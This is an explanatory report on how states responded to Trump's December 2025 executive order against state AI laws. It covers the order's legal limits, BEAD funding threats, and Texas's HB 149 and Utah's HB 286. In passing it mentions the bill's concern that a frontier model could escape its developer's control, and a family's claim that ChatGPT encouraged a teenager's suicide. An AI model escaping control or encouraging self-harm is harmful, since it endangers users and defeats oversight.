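# How Republican-led and Democratic-led states responded to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

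## What the December 2025 order threatens and what it cannot do

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and both Republican-led and Democratic-led legislatures have written their own rules on areas such as hiring and health care. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted more than 149 key state AI laws in at least 40 states between 2019 and July 2025.

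On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to sue states over AI laws that the administration judges too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. Over the following year some states dropped or postponed AI bills, and others passed them. The news outlet Roll Call reported in February 2026 that a state's reaction depended on its politics. States also differed in how much they stood to lose under the order's terms.

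### Two refusals in Congress

Trump issued the order after Congress had twice declined to pass a law blocking state AI regulation. Earlier in 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of the president's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, except through generally applicable laws or laws that help the technology spread. Meta, Google and OpenAI supported this moratorium, while Republican governors and the conservative House Freedom Caucus rallied against it (Kohler 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban*). Senate Republicans then tried to replace the ban with an offer of federal money to states that paused their AI rules.

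Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared the moratorium would harm state laws on child safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

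The 99-1 vote doesn't show how divided Republicans were, since Cruz, who had been bargaining for a pause, must have voted with the 99. The governors' positions are a better guide to that division. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the measure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement promoting the work of the committee's senior Democrat.

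The second attempt, in the annual defense bill, never reached a floor vote of its own. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that several Republican lawmakers and governors had fought the provision alongside Democrats. A bipartisan majority of state attorneys general, including Idaho Republican Raúl Labrador, had also written to congressional leaders opposing it. The House passed the defense bill without the provision, The Spokesman-Review reported, the day before Trump signed the order.

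### The case for one national rule

The administration argues that differing state AI laws are costly for companies and would help China catch up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the order, says that more than 1,000 AI bills have been introduced in state legislatures. It quotes Trump's warning that "China will easily catch us in the AI race" unless one federal standard replaces 50 state regimes. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that a patchwork of rules is hardest on start-ups and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. It also accuses states of forcing "ideological bias" into AI models and singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

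The figure of 1,000 counts bills, most of which never become law, but a small company can struggle with even a handful of conflicting rules. How much the rules conflict in practice is disputed. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that AI companies already adapt their products to different jurisdictions' privacy and consumer laws. As for the race with China, LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* noted that Trump had recently allowed Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced AI chips there. A China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the outlet that such sales could dilute America's main advantage. That criticism is about the administration's consistency and doesn't settle whether state laws slow American companies down.

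### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution and federal statutes preempt, or displace, state laws that conflict with them. Federal regulations can do the same, but only where Congress has authorized an agency to make them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to his own officials. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) stresses that Trump's order does not purport to preempt any state law. The Brennan Center adds that the order gives the Justice Department no new legal powers, so the department cannot sue a state simply for ignoring it.

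A state AI law therefore stays in force until Congress overrides it, a court blocks it, or the state itself drops or weakens it. Each of the order's provisions aims at one of these outcomes, and only the third can be achieved without winning in Congress or in court.

### Lawsuits

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Attorney General did so in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, which JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* cites. The section lists three grounds for suing: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment."

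The first ground appears to rest on the dormant commerce clause, according to *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that this limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. The limit is clearest when a state favors its own businesses over outsiders. Courts apply a looser test to laws that treat everyone alike. That test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

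The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI proposals fail this comparison because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, and that the Supreme Court left such judgments largely to elected legislatures in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Court upheld a California animal welfare law that had large effects on pork producers in other states.

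An older line of reasoning would help the Task Force more. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York internet law because websites at the time could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so one state's rule governed the whole country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this premise no longer holds because websites can now use location tools. It cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites, though that was a free speech case and did not decide the Commerce Clause question.

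Bullock concedes that a state law burdening out-of-state developers while exempting local ones would probably be struck down. On the second ground, conflict with federal regulations, Bullock expects few viable challenges until there are more federal AI regulations. Companies could already have brought such suits themselves, but Bullock knew of none against the best-known state laws.

### The list of onerous laws

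Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to name the "onerous" laws and those the department refers to the Task Force. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department could also name state laws that promote innovation.

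This list determines which states lose broadband money, and its publication starts the Federal Communications Commission's deadline to act. The order defines "onerous" only as conflicting with a policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation, so legislators had to guess whether a pending bill would qualify.

California's SB 53 shows how hard it was to guess which laws would be on the list. The law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensively trained AI systems, to write and publish safety protocols. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed version does not mention it. Bullock took the deletion as a sign that the law's inclusion on the list had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

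### Broadband money and other grants

The most concrete threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, or BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect homes and businesses that lack fast internet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025), a formula in the statute divides the money among 56 states and territories, from $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. Each state submits an initial proposal that identifies the places in need and a final one that sets out its spending. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, must approve both.

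In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the program's rules. It ended the preference for fiber-optic cable, made states adopt new terms for choosing projects and withdrew approval for all "non-deployment" spending, meaning any use of the money other than building connections. NTIA (2026) put the resulting savings at $21 billion, about half the program. Section 5(a) of the order targets this leftover money by directing the Commerce Department to make states with laws on the onerous list ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

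Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, reported that most states would have hundreds of millions of dollars left after paying for broadband connections, and that Texas and North Carolina each expected more than $1 billion. States hoped to spend the money on things like telehealth, cybersecurity and training telecom workers.

But it was far from clear that any state would get this money, whatever its AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *States $20 Billion Under Budget for BEAD So Far* explained that states could already access their full allocations in Treasury accounts but needed NTIA's approval to spend them. Some observers suspected that the agency wanted much of the money back. According to Fierce Network's *A $20B fight looms over BEAD non-deployment funds*, the policy analyst Blair Levin said state broadband officers generally expected to receive none of it. The threat of losing the money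 is weaker for a state that doesn't expect to get it. But Republican senators from West Virginia and Mississippi were still pressing the administration to preserve their states' full shares.

The law is unsettled on whether the administration may attach an AI condition to BEAD funding. The Harvard Law Review essay sets out the usual requirements: Congress must authorize the condition, it must relate to the program's purpose, and its terms must be clear enough for a state to make an informed choice. To meet the second requirement, the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously because disclosure rules for AI companies have little effect on anyone's ability to build a broadband network. ArcaMax reported that in March 2026 a group of lawmakers called withholding BEAD funds on this basis "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment,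 which is a refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

The states have a recent precedent in their favor. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause by requiring grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. Conditions on BEAD money would be harder to challenge. Bullock notes that Congress exempted NTIA's decisions under the program from the general statute on agency procedure. For suits brought under the BEAD law itself, Congress told courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might argue instead that NTIA acted outside the BEAD law, but courts rarely accept that argument. Even a state that expected to win could wait years for its money.

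Section 5(b) extends beyond broadband to every federal agency's discretionary grants, which the agency has some freedom to award or refuse. Each agency must review these grants and determine whether it may reserve them for states without conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This condition also covers more laws than the one on BEAD, because it applies to any law that conflicts with the order's policy, whether or not the Commerce Department has listed it.

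More than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year is discretionary, by Bullock's estimate. Agencies probably can't withhold most of that money over state AI laws, because Congress did not create the grants with such laws in mind. But this varies by grant, and section 5(b) sets no deadline for agencies to review them.

### The FCC and the FTC

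The order gives two regulators tasks that could lead to preemption. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock reports that Lawrence Spiwak, a legal scholar who supports preemption, studied this route and judged it "highly unlikely" to succeed.

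The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement explaining when a state law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Colorado's law is the obvious target. It requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which includes disparate impact (unequal effects on protected groups, even if unintended). The administration argues that a model may have to give false answers to avoid such effects.

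Bullock thinks the Colorado law is a bad one but still expects the theory to fail. The statute covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, and none of its provisions appears to require an untrue output. A policy statement also cannot preempt a law on its own, although the Justice Department or a company could cite it in court. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) quotes Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that attempts to stretch the FTC Act in this way "typically fail."

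### What the carve-outs protect

Section 8 directs two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. This is the one part of the order that could lead to preemption on a broad scale, and only if Congress passes the draft. It is also the only part with exceptions. The proposal may not call for preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on:

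- child safety protections;
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined."

These carve-outs limit only the proposed law. Sections 3 and 5 contain no such exceptions, so the Task Force could sue over a child safety law and an agency could withhold a grant because of one. At the signing, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised, "Kid safety, we're going to protect," according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*. A state could not enforce that promise in court, and under section 9 the order itself creates no enforceable rights.

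The limits of the child safety exception are also unclear. Bullock points out that "child safety" is a broad category, and that legislators could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it. The sponsor of a bill on chatbots for minors might consider it protected while a federal official considers it onerous, and both could cite the order's text.

### Where the threat weighs most

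Bullock considers the funding conditions the part of the order most likely to change what states do, and expects their effect to vary by state. During the moratorium fight, the conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry had warned that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. Politicians in Republican states also have more reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. This makes it hard to test whether party explains how states respond, because a Republican legislature that drops an AI bill may be following the president, protecting its broadband funds, or both.

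The usual measure of party control is the trifecta, in which one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. After the 2025 elections, Republicans had 23 trifectas, Democrats had 16, and 11 states had divided government, according to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2025* and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Virginia was the only state where full control changed, when Abigail Spanberger's victory in the governor's race gave Democrats a trifecta just before the 2026 session.

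## First reactions and the Roll Call report, December 2025 to February 2026

Some of the earliest objections to the order came from Republicans, before Trump had signed it. On 8 December 2025, Trump posted that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and promised an executive order that week. Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied within hours that such an order could not preempt state legislation. DeSantis had just proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida, with parental controls and limits on using people's names or likenesses without consent. According to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*, he also complained that Congress had proposed no coherent rules and only wanted to stop states from acting for ten years, which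 he called an "AI amnesty."

Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was more conciliatory. Shortly before the signing, he called for a different order "focused on human flourishing," with states helping to protect children while the country sped up AI development. At a Politico event in Washington in February 2026, he backed the administration's push to build AI but said he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026).

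### Who expected to be a target

Critics in both parties argued that only Congress can preempt state law. They differed more on whom they expected the administration to target.

Republicans tended to think their own plans were safe. On 15 December DeSantis said that Florida's proposals were "very consistent" with the order and that the state would be well placed to win if the Justice Department sued (Fox Business, *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*). Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of Utah's Senate, said Trump was "looking more at California, Colorado, New York" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*). The carve-outs eased his concerns, though he thought it "not proper" for any administration to use executive orders as legislation. State Representative Doug Fiefia, another Utah Republican, called the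 order an overreach that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

Democrats expected to be the order's targets, with good reason. At the signing, Trump named California, New York and Illinois as places where AI developers might run into obstacles (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). California Governor Gavin Newsom accused Trump and his adviser David Sacks of "running a con" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, promised to see the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order (Axios, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*). Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers (2025), wrote to Trump on the day of the signing, urging him to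 drop any effort to "preempt, punish, or undermine" states with AI laws.

Colorado's Democrats were less united. Attorney General Phil Weiser threatened to sue if the administration withheld funds, but he thought the state's AI law had "much room for improvement," according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Governor Jared Polis had at first supported the federal moratorium and still wanted a national framework. On that question, he was closer to the White House than Florida's Republican governor was.

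State legislators had already organized across party lines. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, wrote a letter to Congress opposing limits on state AI laws, and 280 state lawmakers signed it. In Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025), Guffey said he agreed with avoiding overregulation but would still introduce a chatbot bill in January. Stateline also found AI consumer protection proposals in the Republican-led states of Missouri, Ohio and Oklahoma.

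These statements probably overstate how defiant the states were. Reporters mostly quoted people with their own AI laws or bills to defend, and a legislator who decided not to file a bill had little reason to tell anyone.

### The attorneys general

Joint letters from attorneys general better show how widespread the opposition was. Thirty-six attorneys general signed the letter of 25 November 2025 against preemption in the defense bill. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists four signers from territories and the District of Columbia combined. The other 32 came from 14 of the 15 states that Democrats then fully controlled, nine of the 23 that Republicans fully controlled, and nine states with divided government.

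Colorado was the missing Democratic-led state, and its attorney general wrote to Congress separately. The attorneys general of Texas and Florida did not sign, despite DeSantis's objections to preemption. Before Trump signed the order, opposition to preemption was therefore bipartisan but already much stronger among Democrats.

Six days after the signing, 23 attorneys general warned the FCC against declaring state AI laws preempted, in the State of Arizona et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2025). Two of them were Republicans, according to VanDruff and Gorecki's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), and the two Republican-led states on the filing were Tennessee and Utah. Nineteen states, including Tennessee but not Utah, opposed preemption in an FCC proceeding about wireless service on 15 January 2026, in the State of California et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2026).

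The number of Republican-led states fell from nine on the letter to Congress to two and then one on the FCC filings. This might mean that Republican attorneys general were reluctant to confront Trump's agencies, but a regulatory filing differs from a letter to Congress, and some Democratic-led states also stayed away. New York joined neither filing, and New Mexico and Rhode Island joined only the first.

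### What Roll Call found

The claim that a state's politics explained its response comes from a Roll Call article of 19 February 2026, *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*. The article reported that supporters of AI regulation in Colorado, California and Texas stood by their states' decision to act before Congress did, but that lawmakers aligned with the administration "may be more likely" to take its threats seriously.

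Roll Call interviewed five people for the article:

- Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union;
- Loren Furman, who runs the Colorado Chamber of Commerce;
- Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that co-sponsored SB 53;
- David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank;
- Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group.

None of them is a sitting legislator. The only legislator the article quotes is Fiefia, from a TikTok post he made in December.

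Furman, who represented industry in talks on revising Colorado's AI law, hadn't seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order. She thought the Democratic majority felt that the legislature would make its own decisions, and she expected at least two more AI bills that session. Her account is fairly persuasive because business groups wanted the law changed, so she had no obvious reason to play down federal pressure. But the talks had begun before the order, so it is hard to say how the order affected them.

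For California, Roll Call relied on Olle, who knew of no concern there about losing broadband money. She saw technology executives as a bigger obstacle than the administration because they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees to defeat candidates. Olle had campaigned for SB 53, so she had a reason to present the state as unafraid, but her account fits what Newsom and Wiener had said publicly.

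Utah is harder to explain by party. On 12 February, according to KUER (2026), the White House sent a memo opposing HB 286, a bill by Fiefia that would require developers of frontier models to publish safety and child protection plans. The administration was pressuring a Republican-led state, but by the time Roll Call published its article, the bill had cleared a House committee and its Republican sponsor openly opposed the order. Roll Call also noted that lawmakers had made progress on AI bills that year in two Republican-controlled states, Florida and Utah, and two Democratic-controlled states, Washington and Virginia.

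Roll Call's interviews with five well-placed observers describe the mood in their states before the Commerce Department's list was due, but they can't show that the order changed what a legislature did. Better evidence would be a bill that was advancing until the order came out, and a legislator who said the order was the reason it stopped. Roll Call reported no such case in the four states. Its only direct evidence of Republicans holding back came from Texas, where the legislature wasn't meeting.

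### Texas's AI law

Texas already had one of the country's broadest AI laws, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* called Texas the fourth state to regulate AI across the private sector, after California, Colorado and Utah.

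Most of the rules in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibit using AI for particular harmful purposes:

- Nobody may develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime.
- Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights.
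- Nobody may develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. A separate rule covers chatbots that intentionally imitate a child in sexual conversations.
- Government bodies may not give people "social scores" that could lead to unjustified treatment, or use AI to identify people from biometric data without consent where this would infringe their rights.

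The law requires little disclosure. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Private companies otherwise have no general duty to publish safety plans or assess their systems for bias.

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the law, and a company has 60 days after notice to fix a violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't. Continuing violations cost up to $40,000 a day. The law also creates a program in which companies can test AI systems without the usual state licenses. It overrides all local AI rules, much as Trump wants Congress to override state ones.

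Texas's law is closer to the White House's view than Colorado's is, mainly because of its rule on discrimination. Suppose a company's hiring software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, although nobody designed it to. Colorado's law, as it then stood, would require the developer and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent such an outcome. In Texas, someone must have intended to discriminate, and the law states that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. Unequal results alone don't violate Texas's law, so the order's complaint about false answers doesn't apply to it. *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation*, written by lawyers for Law360, also concluded that the intent standard departs from Colorado's and aligns with the Trump administration.

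Dunmoyer and Welch told Roll Call that parts of HB 149 seemed to fit the order's carve-outs, such as those for child safety and government use of AI. But the carve-outs don't shield Texas from a lawsuit or a funding cut. A federal lawyer might challenge the Texas attorney general's power to demand information from companies about their training data and safeguards. However, the attorney general can use that power only after a consumer complains, and Colorado and California were much easier targets.

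The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione, wasn't particularly worried. He told Bloomberg Government in March that the law was "well within the intent of the White House's framework" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). In his view, other states tried to regulate what AI could theoretically do, while Texas banned specific things that nobody wanted it to do. The law's text largely supports him, though as its sponsor he has a reason to defend it.

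### Why Texas could afford to wait

Many Texas Republicans had opposed federal interference before the order. In November 2025 State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, led a group of 16 state senators who wrote to US Senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn to defend HB 149. The nine Republicans and seven Democrats who signed made up just over half of the 31-seat chamber. Cruz stood beside Trump at the signing of the order in December. Paxton told The Texas Tribune that she wanted Texas to lead in AI but not in "AI generated child porn." She and other opponents feared that the order would discourage legislatures from regulating AI, regardless of its exceptions.

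By February, Dunmoyer was describing "a lot of disappointment" in Texas, where people felt the administration was punishing states for leading on AI. He said lawmakers he had spoken to wanted to "pause and wait and see what happens with the executive order."

Texas lawmakers gave up very little by waiting. The Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had no session in 2026 in which to pass or drop an AI bill, and HB 149 stayed in force in the meantime. The same remark from a legislature in the middle of its session would be much stronger evidence that the order was working.

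Money was the other reason for caution. Roll Call reported that Texas had won approval for $1.27 billion in BEAD deployment funds. Dunmoyer said that choosing between the AI law and connecting rural communities would be "a tremendously hard political decision." But the order threatens only non-deployment funds, so it doesn't present that choice. Broadband Breakfast's *Texas BEAD Plan Approved* (2025) reports that the federal government had approved a little over $1.25 billion of the state's $3.3 billion allotment for building connections, which left only about $2 billion at risk.

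The order never threatened the deployment money, and the award process continued. In October 2026 NTIA approved changes that brought Texas's awards to $1.3 billion, and by December the state was preparing another round, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*. Dunmoyer's remark suggests that the threat could worry people more than its wording justified.

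Abbott had shown the same concern months earlier, when he signed HB 149 while Congress was still debating the moratorium. In a message filed with the bill's final text, he told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules. The order did not trigger that instruction, because it cannot bar enforcement. Still, Abbott was prepared to stop enforcing the law to keep federal money, at least if Congress forced the choice. Dunmoyer thought the decision whether to fight a federal lawsuit could depend on who won the November election for attorney general.

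### Where the threats would fall

Welch doubted that Texas would lose money even if parts of its law fell outside the carve-outs. He told Roll Call that the administration was "far more likely" to threaten the funding of states it saw as Democratic. He expected Texas leaders and the White House to talk through their differences.

The administration's record on climate policy somewhat supported this prediction. Northey and Clark reported that after Trump ordered the Justice Department in April 2025 to target state climate policies, the department sued New York, Vermont, Hawaii and Michigan. None of these states was Republican-led, although Vermont had a Republican governor and Michigan had a divided legislature.

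Welch's prediction also complicates Roll Call's main claim. If funding cuts were more likely to hit Democratic-led states, Republican legislators had less to fear from them and would need another reason to take the administration's threats more seriously. One possible reason is reluctance to quarrel with a president of their own party. The one-page Utah memo, which called Fiefia's bill "unfixable" but offered no legal argument against it, shows how the White House could use that relationship.

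## Utah and Florida: Republican leaders stop AI bills, January to April 2026

The White House memo of 12 February 2026 was about HB 286, a Utah bill sponsored by two Republicans and approved by a House committee with no votes against. The full House never voted on whether to pass it. In Florida, the Republican-controlled Senate twice passed a broader AI bill with the backing of Governor Ron DeSantis, and both times the Republican Speaker of the House refused to take it up.

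### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in January 2026, and State Senator Michael McKell sponsored it in the Senate. The bill applied to companies that had used at least 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train an AI model. Most of its duties applied only to those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of companies that build such models.

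Under the version that went to the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), these large developers would have had to:

- write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks;
- write, publish and follow a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model;
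- report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and the most dangerous ones to law enforcement or public safety officials within 24 hours;
- send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It listed three ways this could happen: a model could help someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

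H.B. 286 would have let the Utah attorney general seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It would also have banned retaliation against employees who reported dangers, and let them sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the state about $228,000 a year and cause a "medium" increase in the regulatory burden.

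Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not touch AI development or micromanage algorithms. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, quotes him as asking companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe." His description was mostly accurate, since each company would have decided for itself how to manage the risks. But the bill also required companies to follow the plans they published, not just disclose them.

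Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* pointed out that the bill resembled California's SB 53, which Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had criticized. If a Republican-led state had adopted similar rules, the White House would have found it harder to present such laws as a Democratic project.

### How the House put the bill on hold

The committee approved HB 286 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation, helped Fiefia present it. Several parents' and children's groups spoke in favor. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, spoke against it.

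The bill reached the House floor on 5 February. Fiefia told members about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, and the House set it aside.

Circling a bill puts it on hold. Under the Utah Legislature's *House Floor Procedures*, a circled bill stays in its place on the calendar until the House votes to uncircle it, and it keeps any amendments the House has already adopted. Only the chief House sponsor can move to uncircle a House bill. Motions to circle and uncircle both need a majority of the members present.

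Snider therefore couldn't put HB 286 on hold alone, and the rules allowed Fiefia to ask for it back. But Fiefia would have needed a majority, which is hard to get when the chamber's leaders are opposed.

PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill-tracking page that reproduces the legislature's log of actions, shows that the House circled the bill on 5 February, a week before the date on the White House memo. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) also reported that the bill had stalled at the beginning of February. These dates conflict with Utah Public Radio's report that the White House sent the memo just days before Snider's motion, which would have made the memo the obvious cause.

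White House officials had privately urged Fiefia several times over two weeks not to move the bill forward, a source told Axios. Axios published this after the memo, so the conversations could have begun before the House circled the bill or just afterward. The source also said that officials had proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy the official he was dealing with. Fiefia later said the memo wasn't a "huge shocker" because he had already heard the administration's concerns (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)).

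So the memo can't be why the House paused the bill, but it may be why the bill never came back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). Fiefia also blamed the administration's intervention. Both had an interest in blaming Washington rather than a lack of support in the House, but the Speaker's comments later that month partly confirm their account.

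### The reasons for stopping it

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long, and its only stated reason is that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." According to Axios, the White House sent it to Kirk Cullimore, Utah's Senate majority leader, who had expected Trump to focus on other states.

The White House relied on persuasion, and its memo did not threaten a lawsuit or a loss of funding. The order's provisions on lawsuits and funding concern state laws, and HB 286 was only a bill. The White House could try persuasion with any legislator who cared what the administration thought.

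McKell gave a second reason, saying the White House had expressed national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked, according to KUER. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security," Cabrera reported. Schultz said the House would keep studying the bill.

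The bill's text gives Schultz little support. HB 286 placed its duties on companies and gave the federal government no instructions. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact their published documents to protect national security.

The argument would be stronger if it focused on the reports that companies would have had to send to Utah about thefts of frontier models and the dangers of models they were using internally, perhaps before release. A federal official could reasonably worry about a small state office holding that information. The bill would have let the office consider national security before passing the reports on, but companies would still have had to file them. If this was the White House's concern, though, Fiefia could have narrowed the reporting rules, and Axios' source said officials suggested no such change.

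Republican leaders also worried that regulating the development of AI would drive companies to countries with looser laws. In December, before HB 286 had a bill number, Cullimore criticized states that regulate AI models themselves but defended Utah's right to regulate how businesses use AI with consumers, according to Cabrera. HB 286 imposed duties on the companies that build the models, so it was the kind of regulation he had criticized, or close to it. Some of Utah's leaders might have resisted it even if the White House had said nothing.

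Supporters of HB 286 replied that it protected children and that the administration had promised to leave child safety to the states. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its word to Republican legislators and argued that party loyalty "should go both ways." A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it couldn't enact child safety protections, but did not comment on the memo.

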